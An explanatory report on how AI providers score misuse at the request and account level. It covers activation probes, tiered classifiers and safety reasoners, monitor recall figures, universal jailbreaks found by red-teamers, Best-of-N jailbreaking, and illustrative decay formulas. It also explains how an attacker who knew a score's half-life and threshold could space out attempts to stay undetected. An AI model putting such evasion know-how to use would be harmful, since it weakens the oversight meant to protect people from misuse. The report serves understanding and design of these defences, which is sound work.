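# Person-Level versus Event-Level Risk Scoring in AI Providers' Misuse Monitoring

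## What providers score: requests, conversations, accounts and people

Companies that run large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, monitor their services, mostly with software, for misuse such as attempts to get help with malware, biological weapons or fraud. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company's classifiers must process trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, usually by giving it a score. Providers use these scores in two ways. Event-level scoring, or request-level scoring, judges a single request, response or conversation by its content, without considering the user's earlier activity. Person-level scoring, or account-level scoring, uses activity gathered over time to judge an account, as a stand-in for the person behind it.

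Anthropic's help page *Our Approach to User Safety* describes checks on both individual requests and accounts. Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write ransomware. A detection model flags the prompt and a safety filter blocks the answer, whoever sent it. A week later, the same account asks how to encrypt a folder of family photographs. The question is harmless, but if the account has broken the rules repeatedly, Anthropic may have applied "enhanced safety filters" to the account, which make the detection models more sensitive. The question then gets a stricter check because of the account's earlier requests. Anthropic lifts the filters after a period with few or no violations.

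OpenAI has built a similar difference into a model. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary for cybersecurity, which it applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. This boundary rules out most "dual-use" help (help useful to both defenders and attackers), which the standard policy usually allows. Astra can therefore answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another.

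Whether a provider should treat an account's next request differently because of the account's past depends on how much misuse the history reveals that single requests do not, and on how much the scrutiny harms people who did nothing wrong. It also depends on whether privacy law permits a company to score its users this way.

### The units of scoring

The smallest unit providers score is a single request together with its response. Scoring it requires only that text, which the provider can discard immediately afterwards, so the method is compatible with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing checks for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. Some researchers prefer the small unit on principle. *Measuring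 Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on spotting psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, proposes scoring only the AI's responses and warns against using the detections to judge specific users. That approach suits a provider that wants to correct its model but does little to help one find a determined attacker.

A conversation can amount to misuse even when no single message in it does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. A user might split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, or gradually wear down the model's caution. If a filter blocks only messages that score above 0.8, five turns that score between 0.3 and 0.6 will all pass, regardless of their combined risk. To score the whole conversation, the provider needs the transcript and a way to tell which requests belong together. Some requests that reach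 OpenAI through its API, the interface that developers' software uses to call a model, carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says that its monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself cannot join these requests into one sequence. A conversation score is still event-level, because nothing carries over into the next conversation.

Unlike a request or conversation score, an account score can draw on earlier conversations. The simplest is a tally of past flags, which a provider can keep without storing the conversations themselves. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores customers partly by how often its classifiers detect harmful content in their traffic and how severe that content is. It also looks for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). But a tally leaves out anything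 the classifiers didn't flag. To find misuse that is visible only across many interactions, a provider has to go back to the text. Anthropic does this for some risks with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and the summaries are then analysed for account-level concerns, such as an automated influence operation.

That need for text led to a dispute with business customers in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, even from organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, though it said that it, too, needs some context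 over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced its own scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under either scheme the conversations must still be stored for a while, but the customer can keep them in storage that it controls while the provider's automated systems search them for patterns.

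Linking accounts to one another depends more on data about connections and payments than on content. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which need not look odd on any single account. The prompts could also look ordinary individually. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods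 and synchronised timing also pointed to coordination.

An organisation is easier to score, since its credentials come with every API request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

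The person is the highest level of scoring, and it requires the provider to know who someone is, through a verified name and perhaps an employer. Providers seek this information for trusted-access programmes, which loosen restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. For most other users, the term "person-level scoring" is imprecise, because the score belongs to an account.

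### Why an account is not a person

The gap had serious consequences in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose owner later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account after human review but did not tell the police, because the reviewers did not see credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to the Canadian government that the perpetrator had also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. Because OpenAI had not connected the two accounts, even an accurate judgement on the first did not carry over to the second.

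Several people can also share one account. If two flatmates share a login and one keeps asking about explosives, the other may get an unusually cautious answer to a chemistry question. The problem is larger with developers' accounts, since a tutoring app with 50,000 pupils may reach the AI provider through a single account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity if it has not given each end user a safety identifier, a code that lets the provider tell users apart. Anthropic likewise invites developers to pass on user IDs in hashed form (scrambled so that they do not reveal a name or address). Even these codes may not identify a person, because OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lets developers send a session ID, which stands for one visit, for visitors who have not logged in.

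Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. A thief benefits from the owner's good standing, and the thief's misuse may be flagged against the owner. An account becomes more valuable to thieves when a provider permits more because of its reputation, which is why OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts among trusted users.

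### Flags, thresholds and error rates

A **flag** is a single automated judgement that a request or conversation may break the rules. For example, a classifier raises a flag when it marks "write me a program that records keystrokes" as possible malware, though the user may be a teacher preparing a security class. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* similarly states that a notice that a request is being checked further does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

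The **threshold** is the score at which the provider acts. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 lets through a request that scores 0.75, but would stop it if the threshold were 0.7. Anthropic's enhanced filters in effect lower the threshold for certain accounts.

Three more terms describe how often such a system is right. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them belong to people who are misusing it.

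- The **base rate** is the share of all accounts (or requests) that really are misuse, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags. If it flags 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones, the rate is about 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are misuse. If the system also catches 9 of the 10 misusers, it has flagged 109 accounts and is right about 9 of them, so precision is about 8%.

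If misuse is rare enough, a system that clears 99% of innocent users will still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it allowed 95.3% of benign biology requests. That is a false positive rate of 4.7%, compared with 1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from Sol's 66.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology request in 1,000 is harmful and that the test results hold in ordinary use. Out of 100,000 requests, Astra would refuse 83 harmful ones and about 4,700 harmless ones, a precision of under 2%. The test counted both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals, so the figures describe the model and its safeguards together. The test requests may well be harder than everyday traffic.

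The same arithmetic is the main statistical argument for looking at an account's history. If 100 of 1,000 accounts that have each broken the rules several times are still misusing the service, the base rate is 10%. A system with the same error rates as in the first example would flag 90 of the 100 misusers and 9 of the 900 others, so precision would rise from 8% to 91%.

That calculation assumes that the system's errors are independent, which is often doubtful. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' computers with their permission, may trigger a flag on Friday for the same innocent reason as on Monday. Treating the two flags as separate evidence then counts the same error twice. OpenAI concedes in the Astra system card that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

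### Record, prediction and trust

A label such as "higher risk" can mean a record of what an account has done, a prediction of what its user will do, or a judgement of how far to trust that user. The Astra system card includes all three. Accounts that reach defined risk thresholds, based on what they have done, may go to deeper review. OpenAI then uses various signals to assess an account's "overall potential for misuse", which is a prediction. Trusted access depends on who the user is and what the work is for.

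The three do not always go together. A virologist who opened an account yesterday has no record of violations and has given no reason to expect any, yet OpenAI will withhold its more sensitive biology help until it has vetted the virologist's institution. A bad record also need not indicate danger. Anthropic's listed reasons for banning accounts include repeated violations of its usage policy, but also account creation from an unsupported location. In practice, a single measure often combines them. Past violations trigger Anthropic's enhanced filters, but a stricter check on the next request makes sense as a precaution only if people who broke the rules before are more likely to do so again.

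The distinction between logging a user's violations and predicting their behaviour or judging their trustworthiness matters legally because EU data protection rules single out profiling, which is the automated evaluation of aspects of a person such as reliability or behaviour. A prediction or trust judgement fits that description more clearly than a bare log of violations does. The distinction also matters for fairness, because a user can contest a logged violation by pointing to the conversation behind it but cannot disprove a forecast about something they have not yet done.

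## How request-level detection works

Request-level detection usually runs while the model is still writing its answer, and it involves no forecast about the user. OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a well-documented example. It covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and it backs up the refusals OpenAI trained into the model.

### One request through the monitor

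Suppose a graduate student asks Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Astra itself may refuse. If it starts to answer, several automated checks can still stop the answer from reaching the student.

An activation classifier is a small model trained to recognise patterns in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the language model computes as it processes text. These numbers carry information about what the text concerns. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on higher-risk uses of Astra. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the streaming answer while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the answer resumes, and the user may notice only a short delay. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers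 separately for each model.

All conversations also go through a two-tier monitor. In the first tier, fast topic classifiers check only whether the content relates to one of the two monitored fields. A question about train times goes no further. The student's question is plainly about biology, and a flag from any one classifier sends it to the second tier.

It then reaches what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a slower language model trained to sort content by a written policy. The reasoner assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of threats, if any applies, and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory-virus experiment among its examples of the dual-use help that this system restricts, so the student will probably get no answer, even if the experiment is innocent. The student's identity and past would matter only if OpenAI had vetted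 the student's institution or rated the account as higher risk.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the activation classifiers, or "probes", that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also uses probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse and limits access to vetted partners.

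### How a probe produces a score

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies the activations for each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results:

score = (1/n) × Σ (w · x_j)

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until attacks tend to score above zero and harmless prompts below it. The developer then picks a threshold.

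Averaging token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains 9,960 tokens of ordinary code and 40 that ask for an attack tool. If each ordinary token scores −1 and each of the 40 scores +5, the average is about −0.98, and the prompt passes as harmless. Kramár and colleagues tried designs that keep the strongest signal instead. One, called MultiMax, uses several sets of weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each. Another averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window average. Either design would detect the hidden request in this example.

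These designs also let the researchers train on short prompts and still get usable results on long ones. Training directly on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar performance.

### Why the cheap check comes first

Kramár and colleagues point out that having a language model read everything might double the cost of the service if the monitor is about as capable as the model it checks. A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe uses. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

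If a service receives a million requests a day and a reasoning model costs one cent per check, checking every request costs $10,000 a day. Suppose a classifier that costs a ten-thousandth as much screens all the requests first, for $1 a day, and forwards 5% of them. The reasoning model then checks 50,000 requests for $500, bringing the total to $501. That total depends almost entirely on the share forwarded. Forwarding 10% would nearly double it, while using a classifier twice as expensive would add only $1.

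The order also affects which mistakes matter. If the cheap classifier clears a harmful request, it never reaches the reasoning model. If the classifier forwards 98% of harmful requests and the reasoning model recognises 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%. A false alarm from the classifier wastes one cent, while one from the reasoning model denies somebody an answer, so it makes sense to set the classifier's threshold low and let it forward plenty of innocent requests. That is probably why OpenAI's fast classifiers look for a topic, which is easy to recognise, and the safety reasoner assesses harm, which is harder.

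Google's researchers tested a system in which a probe scores each prompt against two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. OpenAI's topic classifiers, by contrast, can clear a conversation or forward it, but they can't block it. In Google's tests, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. When the system consulted Flash on 8% of prompts, its error rate was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives most heavily in that error rate, which is sensible for a system whose traffic is nearly all innocent.

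### Measured performance

Astra's monitor largely keeps the design of the one for GPT-5.6, the previous generation. For that earlier monitor, OpenAI published recall, the share of harmful cases that a system catches:

| Field | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one biology case in 20 and nearly one cybersecurity case in five. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so recall on everyday misuse could well be higher. It mixed borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic with conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use.

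Checking both the prompt and the answer helped less than it would have if the two checks failed independently, particularly in cybersecurity. With independent failures, a monitor that caught a case whenever either check did would have an overall recall of about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that a case disguised well enough to pass one check often passes the other. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they fail on the same attacks. OpenAI tries to avoid such overlap between its layers by training the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers.

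The recall figures are reported without a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many innocent people the monitor blocks. A monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%. SecureBio's 4.7% figure for Astra can't be used as the monitor's false positive rate because it includes the model's own refusals.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of that generation, isolates the effect of blocking better. OpenAI used an automated search to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests, and tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further defences, it solved none. The attack took hundreds of steps, so the monitor had many chances to interrupt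 it.

That zero applies to one known attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and they could see the classifiers' labels in real time.

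Astra did better. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that got past its safeguards while leaving its abilities intact, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. Much of the improvement may come from the model itself. With the monitor switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rates were 97.3% for Astra and 5.8% for Sol, although OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat its earlier models.

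Such gains can shrink from one version to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company adjusted what its new models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Google's researchers say that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they suggest combining probes with user-level measures.

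### The case for judging content alone

The strongest argument for request-level scoring is that its mistakes usually do less harm. If the system wrongly flags the graduate student's question, the student loses one answer, and the system treats their next question, about statistics or a cover letter, like anyone else's. An account restriction based on the same mistaken flag could affect weeks of unrelated work. The difference is smaller for people whose whole job resembles misuse, such as a virologist, who may lose one answer after another. It is also smaller in long automated coding tasks, where a single block can halt the job.

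A blocked user also knows which request triggered the block. The student can reword it, show it to a supervisor or complain to OpenAI, quoting the exact text. This is an advantage over a score built from months of activity, but a limited one. The student sees neither the withheld part of the answer nor the category the reasoner assigned to it, and nobody can dispute a pattern of activations by rereading a prompt. OpenAI could explain more, because the safety reasoner writes out its reasoning, and the company has already shown this to outside testers. But the same explanation would help an attacker reword a request, which is why OpenAI leaves details out of its public safeguards report.

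Outsiders can also test request-level systems more easily than account-level ones. SecureBio needed only a set of prompts and access to the safeguarded model to estimate how often Astra wrongly refuses. To test an account score the same way, it would have to create accounts with realistic histories, some innocent and some not, and wait for the scores to develop.

Judging each request by its content alone requires no stored history, so it suits customers with zero data retention. It also ignores the user's reputation, so someone who steals a trusted customer's password gets no extra help with an attack, and a banned user who returns under a new name faces the same check as before.

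### What the text of a request cannot show

Suppose 1,000 people each send the same request for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. 990 want to test their own systems, and 10 want to break into someone else's. A classifier that sees only the text must give all 1,000 requests the same score, so the provider can either refuse everyone, including the 990 defenders, or help everyone, including the 10 attackers. Better training won't change this because the requests are identical. The provider needs other information to separate the two groups, such as who the person is, who owns the system or what the account did before.

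Real requests vary more than that, but in cybersecurity harmful and legitimate requests overlap heavily. Kramár and colleagues chose the field for their study partly because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones and, to some degree, ordinary programming requests. That resemblance probably explains some of the difference between the monitor's recall in cybersecurity and in biology.

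A system without memory also lets people try again. OpenAI argues that one dangerous biology answer getting past one layer of defence is not its main worry, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That argument depends heavily on limiting the number of attempts. If an attacker needs five answers, the monitor misses 5.2% of harmful requests, as it did in the biology test, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting all five answers on the first try is less than one in a million. But with no penalty for blocked requests, the attacker can keep trying, and each answer takes about 19 attempts on average, so all five take fewer than 100. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would have to vary the wording. Still, each failed attempt is evidence about the attacker that a purely request-level system does not use. OpenAI relies on bans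 as well as refusals and blocks to slow such people down.

Other attacks never include a request worth blocking. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole. Someone might ask on Monday how a program handles its updates, on Wednesday why a certain file makes it crash, and on Friday for a script that contacts a long list of machines. A systems administrator could ask all three questions in an ordinary week, so even a perfect request-level monitor would correctly allow each one, given only its text.

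## How an account score is built and what it changes

An account score keeps some of the evidence that a request-level monitor discards, such as a run of blocked attempts. To build one, a provider links each request to an account and combines the flags its classifiers raise, usually giving more weight to serious, frequent and recent ones. If the score crosses a threshold, the provider changes how it treats the account.

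Providers do not publish their formulas for scoring accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe parts of the process but not the weights or thresholds, and OpenAI says its thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. Google's researchers have recommended user-level measures to support the probes in Gemini, but that recommendation doesn't show whether or how Google scores accounts.

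### Linking requests to an account

A login ties each ChatGPT request to an account. When people use a developer's product, such as a tutoring app, OpenAI relies on the developer's safety identifiers to link requests to individual users.

OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash the user's name or email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can count flags against a user without receiving their address. The user is still not fully anonymous, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the developer added a secret value before hashing.

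The link depends on the developer sending the same identifier every time, because OpenAI warns that identifiers do not carry over between its APIs or between sessions. If the tutoring app sends Anna's code with her text requests but omits it from her image requests, flags on the image requests won't be added to her history. A dishonest developer could send a new code with every request so that no user builds up a history. OpenAI also counts risky requests against the whole organisation, which limits what a developer can gain from this.

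Identifiers are optional at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely when it has them, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*. Some developers use the same identifier with several providers. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that forwards requests to different companies' models. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway passes the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which one serves the request, but does not list Google's own models among the recipients. Each provider still sees only its own traffic, so a person with ten flags at OpenAI would start with none at Anthropic unless the companies exchanged data.

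### Weighing the flags

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A provider with such logs can score an account on more than its number of flags. Microsoft, for example, also considers the trend and urgency of a pattern. An account whose flags rise from two a week to ten would presumably score worse than one whose flags fall from ten to two, even with the same total.

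Another Microsoft tool, which gives Azure customers a report on their own end users, comes closest to having a published formula. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) explains that the tool calculates each user's abuse score as a weighted combination of results across all categories of harm. These results come from several kinds of detector, including small machine-learning models and prompts to large language models. The tool then selects either the users who score above a threshold or the N users with the highest scores.

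These two ways of selecting users can give very different results. In an app with 10,000 well-behaved users, a threshold may select nobody, but a top-20 list will still name 20 people. If the app has 500 abusive users, the same list will miss at least 480 of them. A ranking helps administrators decide whose activity to read first, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans. Microsoft leaves the response to the customer's administrators.

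A provider also has to choose whether to score an account by its number of flags or by the share of its traffic that is flagged. Counting flags penalises heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a programmer whose coding agent sends 5,000 requests a week will draw about five false flags, while someone who sends 50 will usually draw none. Using the share makes it easy for an attacker to hide, because adding harmless requests lowers the score. Twenty flagged requests out of 100 are 20% of the traffic, but if the attacker adds 1,900 harmless requests, the share drops to 1%. OpenAI says that a high volume of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks, which suggests a count, while Anthropic's advice that developers restrict users with high violation rates suggests a share.

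### An illustrative score

A simple formula shows how weights, fading and thresholds work together. It is an illustration and not any provider's method. Each flag adds its weight to the score, and the score halves every h days:

new score = old score × 2^(−d/h) + w

Here d is the number of days since the last flag, h is the half-life in days and w is the weight of the new flag. The provider has to store only one number and one date for each account.

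Suppose the score's half-life is 7 days, an ordinary flag adds 2 points, a jailbreak attempt adds 4, and the provider acts when the score reaches 5. A user gets ordinary flags on days 0 and 7 and attempts a jailbreak on day 14. The score is 2 on day 0, 3 on day 7 (half of 2, plus 2) and 5.5 on day 14 (half of 3, plus 4), when the provider acts. If no more flags arrive, the score falls below 5 within a day. To avoid switching a restriction on and off, the provider might keep it in place until the score falls below 2, which takes about ten days.

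The half-life matters as much as the threshold. A security teacher's lesson preparation might draw one mild false flag, with a weight of 1, every week. The teacher's score never exceeds 2 if the half-life is 7 days, but the same weekly flags push it past 5 at the tenth flag if the half-life is 28 days.

But a short half-life also helps a patient attacker. With a 7-day half-life, someone who triggers an ordinary flag of weight 2 every six days will never score above 4.5. An attacker who knew the half-life and the threshold could space out attempts to stay below the threshold, which is one reason for providers to keep both numbers secret.

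Fading reduces a flag's influence, but the provider may keep the record. In the 7-day version, a flag loses more than 99.9% of its weight in ten weeks. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists storage periods for consumer plans of up to two years for conversations its systems flag as violations and up to seven years for the safety classification scores. It does not specify whether old scores affect how Anthropic treats an account. If they do, a score could count against someone for up to five years after Anthropic had deleted the conversation that might have shown the score was wrong.

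### How much repeated flags prove

A provider can use Bayes' rule to work out how many flags should be enough. The rule multiplies the odds that an account is misusing the service by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose there is one misuser for every 10,000 other accounts, and in a given week the provider's classifiers flag 40% of misusers and 2% of everyone else. The odds start at 1 to 10,000, and each flag multiplies them by 20 because a misuser's account is 20 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one.

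After one flag, the odds are 20 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%. A second flag makes them 400 to 10,000, or about 4%, and a third makes them 8,000 to 10,000, or about 44%. A provider would use its reviewers' time well by ignoring single flags and looking closely at accounts with three.

Adding up weights, as the illustrative formula does, is a rough version of this calculation, because multiplying the odds by 20 adds about 1.3 to their base-10 logarithm. The account starts at −4, and three flags bring it to about −0.1, where 0 means even odds. A flag that misusers draw 100 times as often as other people would add 2. On this reasoning, a flag's weight should depend on how much more often misusers draw it than other people do, not on how alarming the content looks. A detailed question about a dangerous virus may deserve a block because answering it could do so much harm, but it may still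 be weak evidence about the person if virologists ask most such questions.

Fading also has a statistical justification. With the same figures, 60% of misusers and 98% of other users get through a week without a flag, so a clean week multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by about 0.61. Four clean weeks after three flags would lower the probability from 44% to about 10%. The drop would be smaller if misusers deliberately pause to avoid detection.

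All these figures assume that the flags are independent. But a single innocent project, such as a programmer's tool for testing their own company's login page, could draw several flags. After the first flag, an innocent user with such a project might have a 50% chance of drawing another the next week, compared with 60% for a misuser. The misuser is then only 1.2 times as likely to draw a second flag, so that flag hardly changes the odds that the user is a misuser.

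| Flags | Probability of misuse if flags are independent | Probability if later flags come from the same project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.29% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.34% |

The programmer with three flags from one project is almost certainly innocent, but a score that treats the flags as independent puts the chance of misuse at nearly one in two. A provider can reduce this error by counting all flags from one project as one, or by capping how much a single kind of flag can contribute. Either fix can underrate an attacker who works on a single project for weeks, so the provider can also look for evidence with a different cause. If the programmer also tried several jailbreaks after each refusal, the login tool alone would not explain them. That may be why Microsoft treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent.

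The right number of flags also depends on what the provider does next. Even if the flags are independent, odds of 8,000 to 10,000 mean that banning accounts after three flags would affect five innocent accounts for every four misusers. An automated check that delays an answer by a few seconds could be reasonable at a much lower probability of misuse.

### What OpenAI does with a high-risk account

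OpenAI calls it actor-level enforcement when it takes measures against an account because of the account's pattern of behaviour. For Astra, the process can start when an account reaches a defined risk threshold in either the biological and chemical monitors or the cybersecurity monitors. A deeper automated review may follow, and in certain cases a manual one.

OpenAI may act on plainly malicious activity, and also on dual-use activity that shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern escalating towards harm. In its examples, requests become grounds for action against the account when they are repeated. The cybersecurity examples are attempts to chain exploits together or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. The example in biology and chemistry is attempts to get practical help that its policies prohibit.

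The possible measures, roughly from mildest to most severe, are:

- additional monitoring
- a more restrictive blocking configuration
- a prompt to apply for trusted access
- loss of access to the most advanced biological or cybersecurity capabilities
- suspension or a ban

OpenAI does not commit to taking these steps in order, as a platform with a fixed strike system might, but chooses among them based on the product and the circumstances. It admits that account-level enforcement is coarse and gives this as its reason for expanding trusted access. The admission fits the calculation above, since a score can show that an account keeps drawing flags but not why. Checking who a user is and what the work is for provides evidence from outside the classifiers that raised the flags, so it can correct errors that those classifiers would keep making.

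A high score can lead OpenAI to examine more of an account's activity, as well as to apply Astra's stricter refusal boundary. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has expanded the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. With that added context, a monitor might connect a question about why a file crashes a program with a later request for a script that contacts thousands of machines.

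OpenAI trained a similar boundary for biology and can switch it on in high-risk scenarios. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses under that boundary. This score does not measure how much legitimate help researchers lose.

Suppose 1,000 people send Astra the same dual-use cybersecurity request and 10 of them mean harm. OpenAI has rated 6 of those 10 as higher risk, along with 50 of the other 990. The stricter boundary refuses all 56, so 50 harmless users are denied an answer because of something they did earlier, while four attackers still get one. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurately the score identifies attackers, and OpenAI's description of actor-level enforcement includes no error rates.

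OpenAI also carries information between conversations for a more protective purpose. Its "safety context" safeguard combines signals of risks such as self-harm and violence from multiple conversations. In these cases, the user's intent may not be clear from any single message, and the model is supposed to recognise the danger and respond in a way that calms the situation.

### Extra checks on every request

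A milder measure is to run extra checks on an account's requests. In help pages for GPT-5.6, written before the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI says that many recent risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger these checks on every request to the Sol and Terra versions, whatever the subject. The user waits while an automated check runs. If the response passes, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a notice that OpenAI can't show the content.

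OpenAI planned to apply these checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, once GPT-5.6 was available in ChatGPT. An innocent programmer who uses Codex to look for weaknesses in a login page on Tuesday might then get a high score and have to wait longer for ChatGPT to translate a menu on Wednesday. In some cases, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use the additional check.

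Each extra check can also be wrong. If it wrongly stops one in 1,000 harmless requests, a user who sends 200 harmless requests while the checks are in force has about an 18% chance of losing at least one answer. If the user reports the mistake with the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may use the feedback to improve its systems, but the account-level checks stay in place.

The checks end once recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period has run out. New requests that look risky can extend that period, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. A user may not know which requests to avoid in the meantime. For example, the developer sergeykomlev describes in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* a warning that did not identify the request behind it.

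A restriction that makes detection more sensitive, as Anthropic's enhanced filters do, can keep a user's score high enough to prolong the restriction. Suppose a user's harmless work normally draws one flag of weight 1 every two weeks. With a half-life of 7 days, the score never exceeds about 1.3. Then one unusual week pushes it above 5, and the provider makes its filters more sensitive. The same harmless work now draws two flags a week, which keeps the score between about 2.4 and 3.4. If the provider lifts the restriction only when the score falls below 2, the restriction will never end.

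The provider could avoid this problem by counting only the flags that its ordinary filters would have raised. Anthropic's help page does not specify whether flags raised only by its enhanced filters count as violations when the company decides whether to lift those filters.

### When the account belongs to a developer

The consequences are greater when thousands of people reach the model through one developer's account. If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can cut off a single end user in cybersecurity cases instead of the whole organisation, though only after warnings and a human review. The developer can contact support to ask for access back before the seven-day period ends.

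OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry are harsher on the individual. OpenAI may first delay a user's answers while it runs additional checks. If it is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks the user's identifier from its models completely, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If OpenAI wrongly blocked Anna in the tutoring app, she would stay blocked for as long as she had the same identifier. The developer could give her a new one, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An organisation with repeated violations can lose access altogether, so the developer would take a risk by vouching for her.

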